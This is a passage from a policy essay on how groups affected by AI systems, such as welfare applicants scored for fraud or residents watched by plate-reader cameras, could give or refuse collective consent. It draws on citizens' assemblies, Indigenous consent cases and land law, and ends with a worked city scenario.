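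The Oxford Internet Institute's *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes?* gives video gamers, single parents and gamblers as examples of algorithmic groups. Software can also group people by their browser or how they scroll, and the result can affect whether they get a loan or a job. According to Wachter, in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, anti-discrimination law protects these groups only if they match a group it already covers, which is rare. It is usually illegal for a lender to reject people for their religion, but not for their scrolling habits.

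Individual consent fails here. Some scholars go further and argue that only the subject of the data can consent to its use, so if the subject is a group, the separate consent of its members is meaningless. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), which summarizes this argument, points out that asking a group chat for consent would be very different from asking an ethnic group. People with a high risk score are harder to ask than either because they share neither a chat nor a history.

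### How an assembly would work

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in detail. It starts when a regulator or a company submits a written request explaining what it wants to do with the data, why, and what the effects might be. The people affected cannot start the process, so a system that no regulator or company asks about would never reach an assembly.

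A neutral organization, such as a national data protection authority, a nonprofit or a new agency, would run the assembly. The company could send people to explain its plans. Neutrality would be harder to maintain when a government wants to use the system, because one state body would be running the process for another. The Philippines had the same problem with its consent commission.

Organizers of mini-publics typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. They then draw 30 to 200 members from those who volunteer, using a lottery that makes the panel resemble the population in traits such as age, gender and income. A consent assembly might also balance people who worry about privacy with people who do not. Paying members and covering their travel and childcare would help poorer people take part.

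Assembly members first learn about the plan from the company, regulators, lawyers and campaigners, and can question all of them. They then discuss it with a facilitator and ideally negotiate terms with the company. To limit the number of assemblies, each would consider a purpose, such as training image generators, before setting any finer rules for different kinds of organization. This saves money but makes consent less specific. An assembly that approved "detecting welfare fraud" in Amsterdam would have approved both the first version of Smart Check and the corrected one, although the two versions made different mistakes.

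At the end, the assembly can consent, consent with conditions or refuse. Kyi and colleagues suggest that it should issue a recommendation only if at least 75 percent of members agree. Under their proposal, regulators and companies that do not follow the recommendation should explain why and consider holding another assembly. Unless a law made its decision binding, a consent assembly would therefore be a form of consultation rather than consent. Kyi and colleagues hope that data protection law might one day accept an assembly's decision as a legal basis for using data. Until then, they suggest, the decision could set a default that each person could change.

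A new panel would meet whenever the technology or the law changed. After a refusal, the company would have to revise its proposal before another assembly considered it. This rule is reasonable, but it lets a company keep asking. If each panel independently had a 20 percent chance of saying yes, a company that asked five times would have a 67 percent chance of getting at least one yes. A waiting period of a few years would discourage this.

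Nobody has tried a consent assembly. The proposal is a speculative design, meaning the researchers imagined a future institution and worked out what it would need. They wrote two scenarios and asked an expert on mini-publics to check that they were realistic. In one, an assembly lets websites collect data to improve their pages, but not to test advertising on users or make the pages addictive. In the other, an assembly refuses to let a start-up train an image generator on photos people had already uploaded to other platforms. The researchers chose these endings, so the scenarios are not evidence of what real assemblies would decide.

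### When the affected group is 4 percent of the population

Suppose a system singles out 4 percent of the population for investigation. A purely random panel would include very few of them:

| Panel size | Average number from the affected group | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.6 | 54% |
| 30 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 100 | 4 | 2% |
| 200 | 8 | Less than 0.1% |

If an affected group makes up 4% of the population and assembly members are chosen at random, the chance that none of them comes from the group is 0.96 to the power of the number of seats. The most common kind of mini-public, the citizens' jury, has 34 members on average, according to Česnulaitytė in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*. About a quarter of juries that size would include nobody from the affected group.

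These figures assume that affected people volunteer as readily as everyone else. Someone who owes money to the welfare office may well ignore an official letter. If affected people were half as likely as others to volunteer, more than half of all 30-member panels would include none of them.

Four people on a panel of 100 could still influence the other members by describing what it is like when investigators arrive unannounced. But they could not block a plan that the other 96 supported, because it would need only 75 percent approval to pass.

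Mini-publics also normally exclude anyone with a personal interest in the question, because organizers expect them to be biased. That makes sense when the aim is to find out what the general public thinks after careful study. A consent assembly would have to drop the rule because it would exclude the people whose consent the assembly needs.

One remedy is stratified selection, in which organizers reserve seats for particular groups. A proportional share of a 30-member panel would be only one seat, so the affected group would need more than its share. With eight seats, a united group could block any decision that requires 75 percent of the panel, because the other 22 members make up just over 73 percent.

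The other remedy is to let some groups decide separately, in their own assemblies, as Kyi and colleagues recommend. In their scenarios, people who use accessibility features, women, and racialized people hold such assemblies. They leave open what happens if a group's assembly disagrees with the general one. When a system puts its burdens on a few people for everyone else's benefit, both assemblies should have to agree. Otherwise, the majority could consent on behalf of the people who bear those burdens.

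The 75 percent threshold should then apply only to a yes. Suppose 70 percent of the affected group would object after studying the plan. If refusal also required 75 percent, a separate panel of 30 would need 23 objectors to recommend it, and a random draw would produce that many only about 28 percent of the time. Otherwise, the panel would probably make no recommendation. If the developer could then go ahead, the objections of more than two-thirds of the group would usually have no effect. Under FPIC, a people that has not agreed has not consented, and the same default would work here.

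Giving the group its own veto creates a risk of holdout. A panel of people under suspicion might refuse every kind of fraud check, including one fairer than the check they face now. Organizers could reduce this risk by giving the panel a choice that Amsterdam's Participation Council never got, between the proposed system and the existing one, with the option of suggesting changes to either.

### Who counts as a member

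Both remedies require someone to decide who belongs to the group. The obvious way to find people scored as high risk is to run the model and invite everyone it flags, but the developer would then have processed their data before asking them, so their consent would not be prior. People would also learn from the invitation that they are under suspicion, which might upset those who are innocent and warn those who are guilty.

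The group also changes whenever the developer adjusts the model. Raising Smart Check's threshold from 0.56 to 0.6, for example, would have removed some people from the group. A developer that sets the threshold would therefore decide who votes on the system. It could leave out the people most likely to object and add them after the vote.

If half the flags were correct, as Amsterdam hoped, about 15 people on a panel of 30 flagged applicants would have committed fraud. They would still be entitled to fair treatment, but their wish to avoid detection is not a good reason to reject the system.

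A broader definition avoids these problems. The city could invite anyone who applies for welfare, since the model would score all of them, and it wouldn't need to score them first. But if the model flagged 7 percent of applicants, a 30-member panel would include only about two people it would flag. The others might reasonably care more about getting their money quickly.

A better source of members may be people whom investigators wrongly suspected under the old system. Amsterdam would have plenty of them, and the city already has their names. These people also know what it is like to be investigated needlessly. This method would miss people whom only the new model would flag, and it would not work where there was no earlier system. It would still be a good way to fill the reserved seats on a panel of applicants.

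### What mini-publics have achieved

Consent assemblies are untested, but mini-publics have a long record. In *Citizen participation and deliberation*, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, counts 716 of them in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected members in total. The number of permanent ones rose from 22 in 2020 to 41 in 2023, according to the OECD's *Innovative citizen participation*. Some have discussed AI. Anthropic and OpenAI helped organize panels on what the public wants from the technology, but that is a much broader question than whether to accept a particular system.

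Members usually agree with each other. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which three-quarters of mini-publics' policy proposals had the support of more than 90 percent of members, and nine in ten had more than 70 percent. A 75 percent threshold would therefore have let most of them through. However, a mini-public can reword its own proposals until nearly everyone is satisfied, while a consent assembly would respond to somebody else's plan, and some plans leave little room for compromise. Kyi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people negotiating privacy settings for household devices reached agreement in 97.5 percent of scenarios, in just over three minutes on average, but such settings are much easier to agree on than whom the government should investigate.

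Studies have found that mini-publics are not easily swayed by the way powerful people frame a question, and that members working together can recognize attempts to steer them. This helps against a company that tries to persuade the panel, but not against one that controls who writes the question, which experts speak and whether the panel can really refuse. Kyi and colleagues accept that companies may try to influence assemblies, so they want a neutral organizer.

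Governments often follow mini-publics' recommendations only in part. According to OECD research summarized in *What are the hard conversations happening around the world?*, public authorities accept at least half of the recommendations in about two-thirds of cases. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) reports that the French government implemented 20 percent of the convention's recommendations as written and another 51 percent in modified form. The government preferred incentives to regulation and was more likely to act on detailed proposals.

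That result is respectable for policy advice but would be poor for consent. Suppose an assembly accepts a system on ten conditions. If the developer treated them as France treated its climate recommendations, it would meet two in full, change five and drop three. The assembly would not have agreed to that system. For conditional consent to mean anything, the developer would have to meet every condition or return to the assembly.

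Irish practice offers a modest safeguard. The government can reject any of an assembly's recommendations but must say why, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025), a study of climate panels in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden, stresses the need for strong political commitment. Panels on AI will probably need it too, especially when the government wants the system they are judging.

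Cost should not be a major obstacle. Česnulaitytė reports an average of about €67,000 for a citizens' jury and €1.8 million for a full citizens' assembly. A jury would have added about 13 percent to the €500,000 Amsterdam spent on Smart Check. A full assembly would have cost more than three times as much as the project. An assembly would therefore make sense only for a national system or for a purpose that many organizations share.

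### Unions, trusts, councils and campaigners

Unions already bargain over AI for people who could not do so alone. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen actors and broadcasters, has made agreements with two synthetic-voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ. Actors can opt in or out and have some say over how the companies use their voices. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) says it is unclear how much these agreements will protect actors, because a model trained on a voice can produce far more than any actor could foresee.

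A union has power because its members can stop working. Volunteers can sometimes do something similar. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes how volunteer moderators closed more than 8,000 Reddit forums to the public when Reddit began making data deals with AI companies. Welfare applicants have nothing comparable to withhold, since refusing to apply would hurt only themselves. A union's interests can also differ from those of the people a system watches. A supermarket workers' union, for example, might welcome facial recognition because it protects workers from violent customers.

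A data trust holds data on people's behalf and decides who may use it. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) recommends such trusts, along with local AI councils. A trust can refuse effectively if a developer cannot get the data anywhere else, as Te Hiku Media can with its Māori recordings. A trust would do little for welfare claimants, because the welfare office already has their files.

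Users could also elect a council. Its members would have a mandate that people chosen by lottery lack, and voters could remove them. But an election needs a list of voters, which a welfare office has for current recipients but not for next year's applicants. Turnout might also be low, which would help well-organized candidates. Mushkani and colleagues warn that participation without power can become a token gesture, which is as true of an elected council as of an appointed one.

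Advocacy groups need no list and can start work before a government announces anything. They often understand a system better than its users do and can keep watching it for years. But they choose themselves and may depend on money from the developer, like some of the groups that signed for Atlantic Yards. Their members may also care more about a principle than the people affected do.

The class action in American courts is another way to represent strangers. A few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, after a judge has checked that they can represent the rest fairly. But a lawsuit normally follows the harm and often ends in compensation, so it works more like a liability rule than consent.

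For a yes-or-no decision about a system that classifies people, an assembly with reserved seats has the best claim to represent them. It can include people who would never join a campaign or run for office, and a developer cannot easily choose its members. But it disbands after it decides, leaving nobody to check whether the developer keeps its promises. An advocacy group could monitor the developer, and should also have the right to request an assembly. It would need funding that neither the developer nor the agency using the system could cut off.

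## Which lessons carry over to systems that classify and police people

The cases differ in who could refuse a project and in what a refusal did:

| Case | Who held the right | Who ran the process | When people were asked | What refusal did | Could they withdraw? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niyamgiri, India | Tribal village councils | Officials, with the company kept away | Before mining | Stopped the mine | Did not arise | All 12 councils refused |
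| Philippines | Communities with ancestral land | A state commission | By law before a permit, sometimes after mining began | Blocks the permit, in law | Can stop a project that skipped the process | One mine operated without consent |
| Peru | Nobody; Indigenous peoples were only consulted | The agency issuing the permit | Before the permit or contract | Left the decision to the state | Not applicable | Approval in every mining and oil case studied |
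| Gran Chaco, Bolivia | Guaraní communities, on paper | A ministry | Never | Not applicable | Not applicable | Plant built |
| Wet'suwet'en, Canada | Disputed between band councils and hereditary houses | The company and the province | Before construction | Did not stop the pipeline | Councils were bound by contract | Pipeline finished |
| Los Angeles | A coalition that could sue | The coalition and the developer | Before city approval | Could delay the project | Bound by contract | Jobs program worked, housing disappointed |
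| Brooklyn | Eight groups the developer invited | The developer | Before approval | Could not stop the project | Bound by contract | Unfinished in 2026 |
| Detroit | Nobody; a mostly appointed council advised | The city | After the developer had approached the city | Could not stop the project | Not applicable | Real benefits, weak enforcement |
| Nevada | The governor | The federal government | After Congress chose the site | Congress overrode it | Not applicable | Project stalled |
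| Östhammar, Sweden | The municipal council | An industry company and the government | Before government approval | Would normally stop the project | Not after government approval | Accepted |
| Ignace and Wabigoon Lake, Canada | A township and a First Nation | An industry-funded nonprofit | Before the site was chosen | Would end the site's candidacy | Until the final agreement | Accepted, under review |
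| San Diego | The city council | Police, with an advisory board | Before use, then every year | Ended the program | Yes, every year | Cameras shut down |
| Amsterdam | Nobody; an advisory council was consulted | The city | Two years after design began | Did not stop the pilot | Not applicable | City dropped the algorithm |
| New Zealand supermarkets | Nobody | The retailers | By a sign at the door | Shoppers had to go elsewhere | Only by shopping elsewhere | Spreading |

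These disputes are well documented but are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often a veto leads to a refusal. However, Östhammar and Ignace each accepted a nuclear waste repository that they could have refused.

### Capture, holdout and representation

Capture usually started with whoever arranged the meetings or paid the speakers. A less obvious form, seen in Bolivia and San Diego, is control over whether the rule applies. This may be the easiest way around a consent rule for AI, because a vendor can describe the same product as a decision system or as a search tool. The agency buying a system should therefore not decide whether the rule covers it.

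Communities held out for a higher price less often than developers suggest, and none in the table clearly refused for that reason alone. Several refused because they did not want the project, and others bargained because they thought they could not refuse.

When two bodies could each claim to speak for a people, the company dealt with the one more willing to sign. An AI developer has even more freedom if the affected group has no representatives, because the developer can choose them. The law should settle who represents the group before anyone makes a proposal.

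*The Institutional Design of Community Control*, a law article about American campaigns over policing and urban development, offers a similar way to judge such bodies. The criteria are whether a body has power or only gives advice, whether its members are independent and include people who usually lack power, and whether it decides early enough to affect how a city distributes resources. Amsterdam's Participation Council included people who usually lack power, but it could only advise, and the city consulted it late. San Diego's council had the power but reserved no seats for the people the city's police watch most.

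### Consent rights for people who are not Indigenous

Some countries give consent rights to people whether or not they are Indigenous. Sierra Leone's *Customary Land Rights Act, 2022* covers all land held under customary law. An investor needs the written free, prior and informed consent of at least 60 percent of the adults in the family that owns the land, and the head of the family cannot lease it alone.

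A director of the palm oil company SOCFIN said the law would block investment and expose companies to blackmail, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sierra Leone new law requires mining companies to obtain express consent*. But in a family of 20 adults, it takes nine to block a lease, so one relative cannot block it alone to get a higher price.

India's 2013 land acquisition law, reproduced by Indian Kanoon, sets higher thresholds. The state needs prior consent from 80 percent of affected families to acquire land for a private company, and from 70 percent for a public-private partnership. By 2014 the government was planning to exempt the partnerships, and most states complained of delays. Business Standard's *Land acquisition law may be eased for PPP projects* (2014) reports that one proposal would have lowered the threshold to 50 percent of landowners.

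Sierra Leone's rule for community land is vaguer than its rule for family land. The Christian Science Monitor's *Whose land is it anyway* reported that 60 percent of a community's adults would have to agree, but the Act requires only "a fair representation" of them. So someone has to decide which members are representative.

Putting the law into practice has been slow. In *Laws of the land*, a report for the charity Christian Aid and its partners, Kurien and Bracher (2025) found that many residents distrusted the village land committees. The law reserves 30 percent of committee seats for women, but some districts did not yet have working committees. Only 34 percent of women surveyed across four districts had taken part in local decision-making forums on land.

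Mosquito control is a closer parallel to AI because it affects everyone in an area at once. Researchers have proposed releasing mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population. *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* points out that residents cannot opt in or out individually, so the community has to decide together. The paper found no clear guidance on how to ask a community for that decision.

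Researchers in Vietnam had to find their own way to seek consent before releasing mosquitoes that carried Wolbachia, a bacterium that can reduce the spread of dengue. *Environmental factors influence the local establishment of Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* reports that they asked 370 households in Vinh Luong and held ten meetings with 828 household participants. Everyone agreed, and the local authority then gave written approval.

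Such complete agreement is hard to interpret. If 1 percent of households had objected, a random sample of 370 would have been unanimous only about 2 percent of the time. Either almost everyone wanted the mosquitoes or some people did not feel free to refuse. A city whose residents unanimously approve a police camera should check whether they felt free to refuse it.

### What changes when the project is software

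A mine's developer can start identifying the affected community by asking who lives within the mine's boundary. Most AI systems have no such boundary, so the best substitute is to include everyone exposed to the system, such as everyone who applies for a benefit, enters a shop or drives past a camera, whether or not the model flags them.

A developer might offer to use software to predict what the group would say. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* warns that systems which model collective views can create an appearance of participation. If a prediction replaces consultation, the group also loses the chance to bargain or to change its mind after hearing from an expert.

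Many people cannot avoid the AI systems that affect them. *The Democratic Deficit in AI Humanitarian Systems* (Ragnet, 2024) describes aid organizations using AI in places such as Ugandan refugee camps without meaningful input from the people they serve. Refugees who dislike the system cannot refuse it individually, because they have nowhere else to get food. Group consent is therefore more important, but it is also less free, since few people will vote against a system if they think the agency might cut their rations in response. The agency should promise in writing that aid will continue whatever the answer, and someone outside the agency should run the vote.

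Software also changes after people approve it. Land law partly addresses this problem. Under Sierra Leone's Act, a lease must describe what the investor will build and how the investor will seek permission for anything else. If the company changes hands, the new owner has to keep to the contract. But a vendor can update a model every week, much faster than a mine can change, and people would not attend a meeting for every update.

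Consent to software should therefore cover limits that people can check, rather than a particular version. Suppose a group accepts a model that flags up to 5 percent of applications, with at least half of those flags correct. An update that only made the model faster would not need a new vote, but one that made it flag 8 percent would, even if the vendor called it a minor improvement.

Software is easy to switch off, which is a reason for consent to expire. A city that turns off rented cameras loses far less than a company that abandons a half-built repository, so asking for consent again every two years gives the group little power to hold out for concessions. Expiry also puts the burden on the agency to win consent again if it wants to keep the system running.

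Some software is hard to give up, though. If a welfare office dismisses its caseworkers after buying a model and the community refuses consent two years later, there could be nobody left to process claims. The office should keep enough staff to work without the model until people have renewed their consent at least once. San Diego's experience with cameras also showed that a chance to refuse later doesn't replace asking people first.

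A national system is the hardest case, because if many groups each had a veto, at least one would probably refuse. Cities can decide separately about a welfare model, but a border control system applies to the whole country, so the national legislature would have to decide after hearing from a panel of the people it affects. A single national panel would create fewer holdouts than one for each region or ethnic group.

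### Would extending consent weaken Indigenous rights?

Many Indigenous organizations object to treating FPIC as a right that any community can claim. The UN Human Rights Council's experts base FPIC on self-determination, a right that belongs to peoples. In July 2023 the three UN bodies that work on Indigenous rights asked all UN agencies to stop equating Indigenous peoples with minorities, vulnerable groups or "local communities." The *Joint Statement by the UN Mechanisms of Indigenous Peoples* (2023) says Indigenous peoples' rights differ in nature and origin from those of other groups. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) welcomed further work on the need for a clear distinction.

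Cultural Survival and First Peoples Worldwide's *Statement towards Discontinuing the Use of the Collective Term* (2022) similarly objects to the phrase "Indigenous Peoples and Local Communities." The Indigenous Environmental Network's *Free, Prior and Informed Consent (FPIC)* argues that only Indigenous communities have the right to veto a project, because the law increasingly recognizes their title to land.

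A government could put two Indigenous members on a panel of 40, proceed over their objections and then claim that it had obtained consent. The right to consent belongs to an Indigenous people as a whole, but on this panel its members would hold only 5 percent of the vote.

FAO and the aid organizations that helped write its manual say that everyone a project affects should take part in decisions in ways consistent with the principles behind FPIC, though they describe FPIC itself as a specific right of Indigenous peoples.

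Drivers and welfare applicants can have a good claim to be asked for their consent without being a people. Their claim rests on fairness, since the system burdens them for the benefit of others, and on the failure of individual consent. A law for them should use another name, such as "group consent," and leave Indigenous rights untouched. Where a system affects an Indigenous people, that people should decide separately through its own institutions, and a city panel should have no power to overrule it.

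### Would the policed group protect offenders or ignore victims?

For about 50 years, radical Black organizations in the United States have demanded community control of the police. *Problems with Community Control of Police*, by Richie, Rodríguez and colleagues, describes the demand as based on the idea that the people most affected by oppressive policing should decide how their communities are policed.

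A random panel would limit the influence of any of those people who benefit when the police are less effective, such as a car thief with a good reason to vote against cameras that detect stolen cars. If 3 percent of a neighborhood's adults had such a motive, a panel of 40 would include about one of them, who could argue and vote but could not decide the result alone.

The objection is much stronger if the group includes only people the system has flagged, which is another reason to define the group by exposure.

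Victims are harder to accommodate, because they may lose protection if others refuse a system. A woman whose former partner has threatened her might want cameras that would spot his car, while her neighbor, whom police keep stopping by mistake, might want them gone. Many people in heavily policed areas have been both victims and suspects. Victims therefore need seats on the panel too. A refusal should apply only to the proposed tool, not to enforcement in general, so that police can propose a less intrusive way to protect people.

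Even so, a refusal will sometimes leave a crime unsolved. Elected councils accept the same risk when they limit searches or cut police budgets. Before the vote, police should estimate how many crimes a refusal would leave unsolved, preferably with figures from a trial or a comparable city.

### Can a majority consent for everyone?

A majority cannot waive an individual's rights. If 39 members of a panel accept a model that discriminates against migrants and one migrant votes against it, the model still discriminates unlawfully against that migrant.

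Medical researchers face a version of this problem in cluster randomized trials, which assign whole villages, schools or clinics to a treatment. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* distinguishes trials that treat people individually from those that treat a whole group at once, for example by adding something to the water supply. When people are treated individually, each person can in theory refuse even if their village is taking part.

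Many AI systems involve both kinds of treatment. A welfare model scores everyone, so only the group can consent to the scoring, but a home visit happens to one person, who can be told the reason for it, object and appeal. The group's consent to the scoring should not remove any of those protections.

*The Ottawa Statement*, a set of 15 recommendations for cluster trials, likewise deals separately with participants' informed consent and with the gatekeepers who protect the group's interests. Who may act as a gatekeeper is still unsettled in medicine. Experienced researchers interviewed for *Researchers' perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials* had trouble finding anyone with legitimate authority to give permission on behalf of a town or social group.

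Sierra Leone's Act combines the two kinds of protection. It gives families and communities a collective right to refuse, but voids any customary rule that stops women from owning or inheriting land. Group consent to AI should likewise be an extra condition on systems that are already lawful.

### Alternatives to consent

Legislation has the strongest democratic claim, because voters can remove the people who pass it, and it can settle a national question once. But a small group, or one with many noncitizens, has little influence over a legislature. Legislatures also often don't address these questions. *Democratic Policing* (Friedman and Ponomarenko, 2015) called American policing agencies the least regulated part of executive government. Surveillance ordinances have since filled some of the gap.

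Group consent would need legislation to make a refusal binding. As a smaller first step in the EU, Kyi and colleagues suggest that regulators record an assembly's decision as a code of conduct under existing data protection law. Such a code needs a mechanism to enforce it.

Courts are better at protecting one person against a majority, but they usually act after the harm, and only for people with standing, the right to bring a case. In 2019, property owners in Koidu, Sierra Leone, sued a diamond company over displacement and pollution. Kurien and Bracher report that the High Court dismissed the case in 2022 because the owners had not signed the mining lease. Their appeal was still pending in 2025, when a higher court froze the company's assets. Welfare applicants do not sign the contract between a city and its software vendor either, so a consent law should explicitly allow them to sue.

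A licensing system would require a regulator to approve an AI system before anyone used it. Experts can test error rates and security much better than a panel of residents, but they cannot tell residents how many mistaken police stops to accept for each stolen car recovered. Sweden used both licensing and local consent for its nuclear waste repository, with a regulator judging safety and a municipality deciding whether to host it.

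Compensation avoids holdouts and gives the agency a reason to keep improving the system. Suppose a model wrongly delays 200 people's benefits each month, and the agency must pay each of them $300. Halving the errors would save the agency $30,000 a month. A group that has already consented, by contrast, may have no way to press for improvement until its next vote. Compensation suits a late benefit better than a wrongful arrest, because money can largely make up for the delay. But a rich agency can keep paying instead of fixing its mistakes, so compensation works best as an addition to consent.

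Consultation with a duty to give reasons is cheaper and quicker than requiring consent. Data & Society (2023), an American research institute, cites evidence from several fields that public participation can improve a project or lead to its rejection. *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle*, by the European nonprofit ECNL, reports that Amsterdam changed its "scan bikes," which use image recognition in public spaces, after involving residents in the design. ECNL helped with the process, so its account is not independent. The city's experience with welfare applicants shows the limit of this approach, since officials can still go ahead after giving honest reasons for doing so.

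Consultation is enough for most public software, such as a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. Consent is worth the extra time and money when a system can send the police or an investigator after someone, people cannot avoid the system, and its mistakes mainly affect a minority.

### A city that wants plate readers

Suppose the police in a city of 500,000 want to install 200 license plate readers in six neighborhoods with a total of 90,000 residents. The readers would compare passing cars with a list of wanted vehicles and flag the ones officers should stop. They would cost $500,000 a year.

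The city auditor, who does not report to the police, rules that the system needs consent. Both the elected city council and a panel of 40 people must then agree. The council represents the whole city, while the panel represents the people most exposed to the cameras:

| Panel members | Seats |
|---|---|
| Adults from the six neighborhoods, citizens or not, chosen by lottery | 24 |
| People whom police stopped there in the past two years and did not charge or fine, wherever they live | 10 |
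| Recent victims of violent crime or car theft in the six neighborhoods | 6 |

The auditor draws the names and keeps them from the police. Some immigrants may ignore a letter from the city, so local organizations help reach them. The lottery still decides who serves.

Approval requires 24 of the panel's 40 votes, or 60 percent, and anything less counts as a refusal. Blocking the system takes 17 members, so the ten whom police stopped cannot do it alone. If approval required 75 percent, those ten would need only one ally. The lower threshold is reasonable here because the whole panel is drawn from people close to the problem.

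A panel can still misrepresent public opinion by chance. If opinion were evenly split, a purely random panel of 40 would produce at least 24 yes votes about 13 percent of the time. If 70 percent of people were in favor, the panel would wrongly refuse consent about 6 percent of the time. A time limit on consent keeps either mistake from becoming permanent.

**Independent advice.** Sierra Leone's government may help communities pay for lawyers but doesn't have to. In this city, the police department must put $100,000 into an account run by the auditor before the panel first meets. The panel chooses its own lawyer and statistician, and the police don't get the money back if the panel says no. Paying 40 members $200 a day for six days costs another $48,000. The total is about 15 percent of the $1 million that two years of cameras would cost. That expense is one reason not to use this process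 for minor systems such as parking chatbots.

The panel first meets before the police look for a supplier, to decide whether it would accept plate readers and on what terms. It meets again when there is a contract to read. At each meeting, members vote separately on whether to go ahead and on what they would change.

In the first vote, only 21 members say yes. Many of the others object that police would keep records for 90 days and share them with federal immigration officers. The rules allow one revision, after which a refusal stands for two years. The police promise to keep records for only 14 days, search only for stolen cars and suspects in violent crimes, and share records with outside agencies only under a court order. They also accept a limit of one mistaken stop in every 50. This time 27 members say yes. A few months later they approve the contract, and the council agrees.

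**Renewal.** Consent lasts two years, and the cameras go off on the last day unless a new panel and the council have renewed it. Some events require a new vote sooner:

- police want to use the readers for another purpose or link them to another database, such as one for face recognition
- they want cameras in another neighborhood
- the supplier changes hands or changes who can see the data
- mistaken stops exceed the limit for two quarters in a row

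Software updates that stay within the limits need only a public notice. Residents can ask the auditor to decide whether a change needs a vote, and if the auditor does not answer within 30 days, the police must suspend the change. Fourteen months later, the police ask to use the cameras to find drivers with unpaid fines. A new panel refuses, but the police continue to use the cameras to look for stolen cars until the original consent expires.

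**Override.** The council can overrule the panel only with a three-quarters vote. It must publish evidence of a serious danger to life and explain why no less intrusive measure would work. The override lasts six months, the council cannot repeat it for the same proposal, and any resident can challenge it in court. This gives the panel less than a veto, but more protection than Nevada had when Congress could overrule the state by a simple majority. In an emergency such as a kidnapping, a judge can allow a single search outside the agreed purposes without reopening the agreement.

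The city cannot fully guarantee its promises, because a state or national law could force it to share the records. The panel consented on the condition that outside agencies could not get those records without a court order. If such a law passes, the police must turn off the cameras and delete the records they lawfully can before asking a new panel whether it agrees.
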